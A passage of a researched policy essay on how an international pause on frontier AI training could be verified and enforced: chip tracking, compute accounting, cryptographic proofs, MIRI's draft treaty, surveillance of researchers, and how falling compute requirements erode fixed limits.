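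| On-chip reporting of activity | Possibly models, code and data | Possibly their queries | Low |
| Limiting the connections between chips | How the chips are wired together | Little | High |
| Re-running declared work | A sample of models, code and data | A sample of queries, unless protected | Not graded |

### From the factory to the data centre

Monitoring is easiest to start at the factory. Governments would register each AI chip as it came off the line, track it through testing and packaging to the data centre that installed it, and refuse transfers to anyone outside the regime. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, because governments could fall back on halting production, which would mean closing only a handful of plants.

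The stock of AI chips is growing so quickly that tracking new chips would soon cover most of it, even if tracking started late. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, two years after tracking began, at least nine-tenths of the computing power in use would come from chips made in tracked factories. But the untracked tenth could be as large as the entire stock when tracking began, and someone would still have to find those chips.

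Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware, has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% to particular facilities. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so an intelligence agency could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, so the largest hidden cluster could contain roughly that many at most.

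Satellites can find large data centres. In one test, image-recognition software identified every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones in the sample. Ten megawatts is about the power demand of 10,000 H100-equivalents, meaning chips with the combined processing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s. A small data centre looks like an ordinary commercial building from outside and uses a similar amount of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner could hide a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or even one of 100,000, although they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

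*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would limit training to 10^24 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach the limit in about three days, and 1,000 would reach it in a month. Satellites alone therefore can't enforce a limit that low.

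Once the authorities have found a chip, they need to know that it stays where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspectors could start checking this immediately by counting the chips in each data centre and installing security cameras. Alternatively, the chip could answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show how far away it could be. A reply within 10 milliseconds would place the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip would sign the reply with a secret key, and the method would fail if anyone extracted the key. This method would reveal much less than an inspector's visit, but it would require chips to be more secure.

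Inspectors inside a data centre would learn how many chips it has and how they are connected, and could make sure that some or all of them were switched off. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Shavit cites the START nuclear treaties as a precedent, under which Russia let American inspectors randomly check its missiles because it wanted the same assurance about American ones. Data centre inspections burden the owner, who may lose trade secrets, and the host government, which may have to admit foreigners to sites it considers militarily important. They hardly affect the data centre's users as long as the inspectors only count chips.

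### What are the chips doing?

During training, a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, sit in the chips' memory. Shavit proposes that firmware, the software built into a chip, would occasionally save a copy of them. The chip's owner would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and weights at intermediate stages. Inspectors would pick chips at random, ask for the transcript behind each saved copy, and repeat part of the training to check that the transcript produces those weights. The owner could commit to the records in advance by handing over only their hashes, short digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the records.

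Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 5,000 of them for a forbidden run, and each of the 5,000 has saved a copy of the weights. An inspector examining 90 chips at random would have a 99% chance of picking at least one of the 5,000. If the company used only 500 chips, the inspector would have to examine about 920 for the same chance. The number of inspections needed depends on the share of chips involved, so the method works best against large violations.

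This assumes the inspector has a complete list of the company's chips and that nobody has tampered with the firmware. Shavit wants the system to withstand hackers working for a national government, and he presents it as a set of unsolved engineering problems.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, avoid relying on any one device. Their working paper, which RAND published before formal peer review, describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough when fully developed:

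- security features built into AI chips
- network taps, which copy the data that passes between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

The built-in features could monitor a chip's activity most precisely, but they require trust in whoever made the chip, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. Taps and sensors may work with existing chips, though the best taps would need new hardware. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they expect that people will be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Eighteen expert interviews and a literature review are a reasonable basis for a research plan, but they can't show that a device will withstand an attack by a hostile government.

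Another proposal is to fit a secure processor next to each AI chip to save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it can communicate with. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Eight months later, Barnett and colleagues still gave such hardware their lowest grade.

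Hardware that can block forbidden work can also be abused. Whoever controls a remote off-switch for the world's AI chips could use it against a political opponent's data centre as easily as against a rogue laboratory. The switch would resemble the home cameras in the earlier example of turnkey totalitarianism, except that it would shut down businesses rather than spy on households. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of it. That would help if the parties were independent and the hardware let none of them bypass the others, but both conditions would also need to be checked.

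### Telling training from use

Many proposed rules would ban large training runs but let people keep using existing models. The same chips can do both, so inspectors can't tell which is happening by looking at the equipment.

One promising method is to restrict the connections between chips. Chips training a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while text answers to users take up very little. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The group could efficiently run a model that answers questions, but it couldn't contribute efficiently to a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. The method is crude, though, and advances in training over slow connections would weaken it.

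Compute accounting is more flexible. The owner declares what the chips have been doing, and inspectors verify a sample of the declarations to check that too little computing time is unaccounted for to allow a violation. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors could account for 95% of them, 1.08 million would remain. On H100s running at 40% of their top speed, that is about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to break the draft treaty's limit. The same 5% gap wouldn't matter under a limit a hundred times higher. A low limit therefore needs very precise accounts, which require inspectors to look at more of what people are doing.

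To verify a declaration, someone has to rerun part of the work and check whether the result matches. AI chips do many low-precision calculations in parallel, so the same work can give slightly different results each time, and a dishonest owner can blame a discrepancy on this noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes that owners also report the information needed to reproduce the result exactly. A check would then either pass or fail, and the owner couldn't blame a discrepancy on noise.

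But exact repetition doesn't solve the privacy problem. Repeating a chatbot conversation about somebody's illness, for example, ordinarily requires the text of the conversation. This could be done in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything, but Scher and Thiergart say that would be hard to achieve.

### The people who still have to be watched

Half of Baker and colleagues' layers depend on what people reveal rather than on what chips do. People have to buy and install a hidden data centre's equipment and write its code, and a whistleblower could reveal a site that satellites had missed. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include using financial intelligence and utilities' electricity records, and monitoring where AI researchers work. Barnett and colleagues go further and consider monitoring important researchers' computers and tracking their locations to make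 sure they haven't joined a secret project.

Scher and Thiergart grade tracking researchers "high", surveillance of their work "medium", and on-chip reporting "low". They note that greater access, such as physical inspections, can often make up for missing technology. They mean this as encouragement, but it also implies that a government forced to act quickly would get a more intrusive regime than one that had spent years preparing. If an AI disaster led to a sudden agreement next year, inspectors and informants would be available, but most of the less intrusive monitoring hardware wouldn't be.

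Even so, the people under suspicion would mostly be the staff of AI companies, chip suppliers and data centres, rather than all 8 billion people, as in the High-tech Panopticon. Some methods are also ordinary. Many industries already have legal protections for whistleblowers, and a protected channel for reporting a crime is far less oppressive than a requirement to report one's movements. Baker and colleagues are more worried about interviews that use improved lie detectors, because governments could abuse the same technology elsewhere.

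### Are chips like uranium?

Shavit compares his system with the inspection of nuclear plants. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Since 1970, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has let states build reactors while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they aren't making weapons. Shavit credits this arrangement with helping to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while 33 countries use nuclear power, but North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb.

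thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, argues that the comparison fails. The essay, which also appeared on LessWrong, responds to Shavit's 2023 paper among others. By his own account, its author is an expert on the computing that AI training and inference require, and he played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls. He supports some export controls and some rules that make suppliers identify their customers. What he opposes is heavy control over the world's supply of compute, because he thinks it could create a permanent authoritarian society.

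He argues that uranium has only two main large-scale uses, bombs and electricity. Electricity is useful for almost everything, but inspectors can guard the uranium without monitoring how people use the electricity. AI chips, by contrast, are themselves useful for almost everything. He sees no way to control them to the proposed degree without a large intrusion into the privacy and freedom of all people and industries. He says he spent many months looking for a method that would block only the excessively risky uses and keep the others private, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

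Another difference between uranium and chips strengthens his case. Enrichment changes the uranium, so inspectors can measure a sample to find out whether somebody has made it more suitable for a bomb. But a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same afterwards as one used only for permitted work. Shavit acknowledges that socially beneficial and criminal training need the same hardware and differ at most in the code and data. To tell them apart, an inspector has to learn something about the code and data, which the owner and users want to keep private.

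But thedavidsj treats very different controls as if they all required that knowledge. Registering chips lets the authorities know who owns them, and limiting the connections between chips makes it hard to train a large model, without anyone reading users' queries. Neither control requires a large intrusion into the lives of ordinary users, though both could restrict what those users can do. His objection applies much better to a rule such as "no one may use AI to design a weapon", because the authorities can only identify violators by inspecting the content of the work.

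This creates a trade-off between privacy and freedom. Switching off all the chips is the crudest rule but also the most private, because the government never needs to know what anyone was doing with them. If it wants to allow cancer research but forbid research on dangerous AI, it has to be able to tell the two apart. The more good uses it tries to permit, the more it has to learn about what people are doing, unless they can prove they are following the rules without revealing their work.

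### Proof without disclosure

Cryptographers already know how to construct such a proof. A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For AI, it can show that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping both the model's weights and the user's question secret. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that existing systems can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, and the most advanced models are much larger.

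If each proof occupies one machine for 300 seconds, a service that answers a billion queries a day would need about 3.5 million machines to prove them all. If inspectors asked for proofs of only one query in 10,000, chosen after the service had committed to its records, about 350 machines would be enough. Spot checks could therefore make proofs practical for enforcing rules about large amounts of computing, but they would do little to stop someone who needed only one dangerous answer.

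Anchuri and colleagues replace a full proof with a statistical check, which takes less computation. The operator commits to a record of the steps by which the model reached its answer, then discloses a few entries along randomly chosen paths through the calculation. The check relies on different models leaving different traces. They designed it for customers who want to know that a cloud company used the model they paid for. A government trying to hide a weapons programme would have far more money than a cloud company and a stronger motive to defeat the check.

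Full proofs remain impractical for the most advanced models. *Beyond Training* (2026) classes zero-knowledge proofs of inference as needing further research and development. Researchers have demonstrated them on small models, but none of the four vendors it examined sells them, and at the frontier they require orders of magnitude too much extra time and computing for commercial use. Proofs of training face the same problem on a larger scale, and Shavit rejected them for large training runs in 2023 as too inefficient. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measures the overhead of proofs for inference, light fine-tuning and small-scale training, none of which comes close in scale to the months-long runs that an agreement would most need to check.

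Specialized hardware can keep data private with less overhead than mathematical methods. Some Nvidia chips already support Confidential Computing, which runs code in a sealed area of the chip so that the chip's owner can't see the data. Two governments could agree on a program that examined a model inside the sealed area and reported only whether it had passed. This protection depends on how the chip is built, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

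On present evidence, thedavidsj is right that nobody can block only the dangerous uses of the most powerful AI while keeping everyone else's use private. No one has demonstrated a system that does this at full scale against a hostile government. His pessimism about whether such a system will ever exist is much less well supported. He reports a failed search, which is some evidence because he is an expert, but he doesn't prove that the search had to fail, and researchers have since made the checks more efficient and more exact. The evidence favours supporters of compute governance on simpler matters, such as who owns large numbers of chips and whether a known data centre is running.

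A government that had to enforce a strict limit now could use the fallback that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, which is to cut the power to a data centre if inspectors can't tell whether its work is permitted. That would protect the users' secrets, but all of them would lose the service, including those who had done nothing wrong.

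## What would a global pause have to monitor, forbid and punish?

Cutting the power to a data centre stops training there, but a worldwide pause would also need a rule about which training is allowed, a way to find undeclared chips, and a way to deal with people and governments who refuse. The most detailed plan is the draft agreement that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025, which is written out article by article with a commentary. Scher and colleagues regard many of its numbers as guesses, but it is specific enough to show what a pause would require of people.

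An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and a technical body under it would do the daily work. The council's first and perhaps only members would be the United States and China. Like the Halt that MIRI favours, the agreement would have no fixed end date. While it lasted, people could keep using existing AI systems as long as inspectors could check what the chips were doing.

### What could people still train?

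The draft sorts training runs by size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Anyone may do it without telling the authorities |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer must report it first and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from approved exceptions such as medical technology or self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Forbidden |

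By the middle of 2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that took about 3 × 10^24. Anyone can download many of these models, so nobody could recall them all. The draft therefore lets people keep using them and restricts only how much further they can train them. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because better methods will produce more capable models with the same amount of computing.

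In the middle band, the developer would have to show inspectors all the training code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. A company training a model on hospital records would have to let foreign inspectors examine those records under supervision, but the inspectors couldn't take copies. If the model began to show worrying abilities, the technical body could order the company to stop.

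### Half a million dollars' worth of chips

Nobody could enforce these limits if people could keep thousands of chips in private. The draft would require any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor continuously. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

At half their top speed, 16 H100s would do about 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second, or 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP a year, and would take four years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume a less precise number format, which the chip handles twice as fast. Either way, a small group with legal hardware would have to run it almost nonstop for years to train one forbidden model.

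The limit on further training is much easier to break. At the faster rate, the same 16 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so somebody could download a powerful old model and illegally improve it in that time on hardware that inspectors had no reason to visit. Owners could also pool their chips. If a hundred owners with 16 H100s each could train together over the internet without losing efficiency, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week. The draft therefore treats chips that work together as a single cluster, wherever they are, and bans research into training across scattered sites.

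Scher and colleagues propose that governments start with the largest clusters, registering those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by the tenth day, and above 100 by the hundredth. Their timetable allows two years to find the rest, but the text of their proposed agreement gives countries 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The longer estimate is more believable, because a few dozen chips can fit in an ordinary office.

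Authorities can find big sites using satellites and electricity records, but to find clusters of around a hundred chips or fewer, they would depend on sales records, inspections, informers, and stings in which officers pretend to buy or sell chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for more than 5,000 clusters just above the limit.

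Most owners of large data centres could leave their chips in place. Owners of smaller clusters would usually have to move them into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments might offer to buy the chips or subsidize the electricity, which would give owners a reason to come forward and make the chips easier to find.

### Why a pause on training becomes a ban on research

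Controlling chips would not stop people from finding better ways to use them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the improvements in methods behind two leading models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Researchers had developed about half of these improvements with less computing capacity than eight H100s, and the draft lets anyone own the equivalent of sixteen without inspection. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would still want bigger clusters to test them. But much of the research could continue in places that Scher knows of no reliable way to detect.

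The draft also restricts research, because better methods would make smaller and smaller clusters dangerous. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, the design of more efficient AI chips, and advances in manufacturing them. Countries would have to stop people from doing the prohibited part of this research, and could not fund, host, publish or teach it themselves. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal.

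That boundary is hard to draw. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, came from researchers working on machine translation, which looks like a particular application. Under the draft, the technical body would decide what counts as restricted research. Its director could move the boundary at once if waiting posed a security risk, so a professor might commit an offence by repeating a lecture that had been legal the day before. The change would stand for 30 days before the Executive Council had to approve it.

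The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about the design of nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Knowledge about AI would be harder to keep secret, because much of it began in universities and companies and is already public.

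### How many researchers?

Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many people matter for enforcing a pause. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in the reports on six leading AI models and got 2,708. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. They also note a common belief that only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, the main chip companies employ roughly a million, and tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge of AI.

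This is far fewer than the 8 billion people who would wear tags in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon. If governments monitored 50,000 researchers and wrongly flagged one in a thousand each year, they would accuse about 50 innocent people a year. The same error rate across 8 billion people would mean 8 million false accusations. But the researchers would face closer supervision than people in almost any other profession. The draft suggests tracking where they work and having American and Chinese officials interview them. A scientist in California might have to answer a Chinese official's questions about her research, perhaps with a US official present.

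Each country would set its own penalties, which would have to be proportionate and severe enough to deter people. Scher and colleagues point out that the Atomic Energy Act allows imprisonment for unauthorized disclosures. They also raise the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Scher thinks prison sentences are plausible. He guesses that total effort on the most advanced AI research would fall to 1% to 10% of its previous level.

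He calls that figure speculative. If it is right, a field of 50,000 researchers would still have between 500 and 5,000 working illegally, assuming effort fell in proportion to the number of people. Even 500 is about as many as may be critical today, although the most important researchers are also the easiest to identify and watch.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying a research ban, or to make disobedience harder. He groups them by target, such as secret projects or declared companies. The table below sorts them by how intrusive they are, mildest first. The order is partly a matter of judgement, since an interview, for example, can be polite or hostile.

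| What it involves | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Asking people to speak up or sign a statement | Whistleblower programs; public condemnation of secret projects by national leaders; education for researchers; compliance statements from several employees |
| Looking at a company's records, products and supplies | Record-keeping and disclosure; tests for unexplained improvements in AI models; monitoring of chip design tools; monitoring of chip factories; preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing the spread of such AI; guarding existing algorithms and data |
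| Checking research and computing as they happen | Registration of research plans; review before publication; AI review of code; resident auditors; review of training methods; review of training data; monitoring chips for forbidden experiments; restricting chips to approved models |
| Watching or questioning particular researchers | Interviews; lie detectors; monitoring software on work devices; secured workplaces without personal devices; intelligence gathering on known targets; search warrants |
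| Watching or testing people who may have no connection with forbidden research | Intelligence gathering to find unknown projects; sting operations; classifiers that read the inputs and outputs of all AI use |

A monitoring method's intrusiveness is a poor guide to its effectiveness. Lie detectors, for example, are intrusive and unproven. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best means of finding secret projects. A secret project needs staff, some of whom may fear superintelligence as much as the governments that banned it do. He suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and large rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010.

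Scher favours automatic review of code and automatic monitoring of how people use AI for companies that have declared themselves. The monitoring would affect the general public, because a classifier (software that sorts material into categories) would read people's prompts and the AI's replies to find anyone using it for forbidden research. Many AI companies already run classifiers to catch other misuse, so the new requirement would be proving to outside inspectors that the system covers everything.

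Suppose that AI services answer a billion queries a day and the classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000, an invented error rate. It would flag 100,000 innocent queries every day. Scher wants software to do most of the reading and pass only suspicious cases to people, but those people would still have to open a lot of private conversations.

Governments would need to monitor how people use AI only if people could legally use AI capable of doing the forbidden research. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing systems weren't obviously good enough to make much difference. By June 2026 Scher expected AI to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. Copies of an AI are easier to make and hide than human researchers. Governments could leave ordinary users alone if a pause began before such systems existed, but might have to read users'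 prompts if it began later.

Scher warns that people could misuse some of these mechanisms for political repression, to suppress legitimate research, or for much wider surveillance. The risk is greatest when a government closely monitors the people who might commit a vaguely defined offence. AI researchers are also the people best able to tell the public when a government is misusing AI, and a government that could search their devices, review their papers and redefine their crime could easily silence them. MIRI's general answer is that uncontrolled AI development is the greater threat to freedom. The protections for whistleblowers would help against violations of the agreement, but not against abuses by its enforcers.

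### Who can inspect the inspectors' bosses?

A country that suspected another of cheating would first ask it for an explanation. The accused country would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer was unconvincing, the Executive Council could order an inspection, and the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Until it did, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

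The Council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site. If both countries agreed to an inspection, any other member would have to admit inspectors. The inspected country would also have a say in which inspectors came.

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to rely heavily on their own intelligence services. Each would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its activities from them, and the technical body would pass everything it learned to both. The two countries may refuse to sign without a veto over inspections, but the veto makes formal inspection weakest where most advanced AI development happens. If China refused an inspection, for example, the United States would have to decide from intelligence alone whether China was cheating or protecting a military secret.

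### From sanctions to airstrikes

If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Members could also restrict trade and assets, refuse visas, and appeal to the UN Security Council. If these measures failed, or if there was no time to try them, the draft would allow "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks to sabotage AI projects, seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres.

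Any member could take such action if it had credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence. It wouldn't need the Council's permission, but the Council would review the action afterwards. The force would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to state publicly what would make it end the attack. It couldn't annex territory or use the operation to change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

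Two clauses in the draft broaden the threat. One presumes that any unauthorized training above the draft's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, and the other allows action against countries that never signed. Members could therefore consider a non-member a lawful target for training a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than DeepSeek-V3 used. Proportionality should protect that country from being bombed over one modest model, but the attacking country would be the first to judge what was proportionate.

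Non-members would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, then hand over or destroy all its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and it would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. The draft is much stricter on non-members than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. MIRI thinks a single unsafe superintelligence would end civilization, which the spread of nuclear weapons to those four states has not done.

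Scher and colleagues cite precedents for using force. The United States bombed Iraq in 1998 after it failed to comply with weapons inspections. The Stuxnet cyberweapon, reportedly American and Israeli, destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war that the agreement is partly meant to prevent. Any threat of force against the United States or China would have to come mainly from the other, so the pause depends far more on both countries wanting it than on the ability of either to impose it.

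### What could a lighter pause leave out?

Other designs would drop some of this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a plan to control who can make, buy and use large amounts of computing power. One of its authors belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. The plan's mechanisms don't include a ban on research. Enforcing it would therefore not require interviewing researchers, reviewing their papers or putting monitoring software on their computers.

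One mechanism would license each chip for a fixed number of FLOP. Once the chip had used them up, it would stop or slow down until its owner obtained another licence. This mechanism could work even without an internet connection. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of large customers and ask what they were doing. Chip factories would have production quotas. Most penalties would fall on companies, ranging from fines and lost licences to the seizure of chips. Cloud companies that failed to check their customers could face criminal prosecution.

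Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as a typical first limit in regulatory proposals. Raising MIRI's limit tenfold would let governments search for clusters of at least 160 H100s, instead of 16, with the same margin of safety. This would remove most of the hardest searches, but developers could train more powerful models.

The technology isn't ready, however. Licences enforced by software could arrive within about a year, but a skilled attacker might forge them, and tamper-proof hardware would take several years. Limiting the connections between chips already looks less promising. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which large-scale training worked about as well with roughly a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Without a ban on research, more results like that would follow. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly revise the limit as methods improve,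 so the plan might leave researchers alone at first but later require searches for much smaller clusters.

Governments could also install the licence system, renew licences automatically and refuse renewals only if they saw a clear danger. This conditional pause would let AI development continue until the danger appeared, but before then the authorities would still have to find the chips, fit the controls and decide who held the keys. Even unused, the system would create a risk of turnkey totalitarianism, at least for computing.

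The simplest rule would be to stop making AI chips, which Barnett and colleagues call a Chip Production Moratorium. Advanced chips come from only dozens of factories, which are expensive, large and fragile, and rival governments could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that they had shut. The moratorium would not require monitoring how existing chips were used. Barnett and colleagues think controls on those chips and on research would help, but might not be needed to delay dangerous AI by decades if the moratorium started early enough. The moratorium would deprive everyone of any benefits from new chips, and each year it was put off would add to the stock of chips it didn't cover.

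Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, one of the plans Barnett and colleagues compare, relies more on the courts. It proposes hardware limits to prevent the largest projects, and greater legal liability for developers of systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Liability needs no inspectors because injured people bring the cases. It would discourage companies from taking moderate risks but not from risking human extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

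A short pause would need the least force. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years. So a six-month pause would need little more than American law, and a two-year one would need the United States and China to check on each other, but neither would require threats against the rest of the world. Scher and colleagues think that even five years might not be long enough to make superintelligence safe. If they are right, most of the coercion in their draft is needed because the pause must last long enough for every other country to catch up.

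## Does a long pause need more surveillance every year?

A fixed limit on training compute can become less effective over time, which matters for a pause that lasts decades but can be ignored in one that lasts six months. The draft agreement bans training runs above a set number of FLOP, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. A limit that rules out a dangerous model this year could permit one just as capable a few years later, even if every country still obeyed it.

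The authorities could respond by lowering the limit and searching for smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year, and they accept that the smallest cluster inspectors must find would shrink at the same rate. Their threshold of 16 H100s would fall to a single H100 in about two and a half years. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer alone cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' worth of progress, and inspectors might have very little warning of another invention like it.

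If this continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train something dangerous. Scher and colleagues say it's unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer machines, and that doing so would certainly not be "morally desirable". The main attraction of monitoring chips was that it left nearly everyone alone, and that would no longer be true if home computers had to be monitored too.

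### How fast does a fixed limit lose its force?

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who studied models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects similar figures, including a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic.

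Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists a December 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues of sixfold a year, with a 95% range from twofold to fiftyfold. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher gets either 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how he averages his results.

The table applies these rates to a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today. The last column starts from two years, which is how long a run of that size would now take on 16 H100s, the most anyone could own without inspection.

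| Yearly fall in computing needed | Where the rate comes from | Years until 10^21 FLOP is enough | Years until 16 H100s could do it in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| 6 times | Epoch AI | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 | 0.8 |

One H100 could finish a run of 10^21 FLOP in about 12 days, and the draft would let anyone do runs up to ten times that size without telling the authorities. So even at the slowest rate in the table, the draft's limits would stop working within a decade. But these estimates are very uncertain, and the range for the sixfold estimate alone runs from ten years to less than two.

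The rates also measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the training compute needed for a capability falls after somebody first reaches it. He took models released between 2023 and 2025, chose a level of performance on standard tests, and drew a line through the models that had each reached it with less training compute than any before. He did this for twelve levels and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of anywhere from about 2 to about 30,000 a year, which is why the choice of average matters so much. His overall guess for the next year is a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

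In the comments on the full post, one reader objected that such widely spread results show the method is unreliable. The reader also pointed out that developers increasingly tune models to the tests, and that newer models do more of their computing when people use them, which a count of training compute leaves out. The reader and Scher disagreed less about the trend. The reader forecast a roughly thirteenfold fall over the year to September 2026, and Scher thought that quite likely too.

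Catching up is easier partly because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computing, not counting the computing used to train the larger model. Distillation requires a model that already has the capability. If a pause began before anyone had trained a dangerous model, developers would have none to distill, and the computing needed to train one would probably fall more slowly than Scher's figures suggest. His figures would apply if the pause began afterwards.

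All of these estimates come from years when companies were increasing their spending on AI, and part of the progress may depend on that spending. Epoch AI's post puts the current rate at about tenfold a year but argues that new algorithms probably don't explain most of it. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier, in 2019, yet the two designs aren't very different. Better training data probably accounts for much of the gain.

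Another part may come from a few inventions that help more as models get bigger. Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments the post describes, compared a modern transformer with an older design called an LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient in a run about 30 times larger. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. That is a very long extrapolation, since their largest experiments used only 10^18 FLOP. But if the pattern holds, developers under a cap on the size of training runs would also miss some of the efficiency that comes with size, and the cap would weaken more slowly than the table implies.

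### Can a research ban hold the limit in place?

The draft's remedy is to forbid research into better training methods, which it defines to include selecting and generating data. The definition has to include data work if data accounts for much of the progress, but including it makes the ban wider and its boundary vaguer, because preparing good training text can look a lot like ordinary editing.

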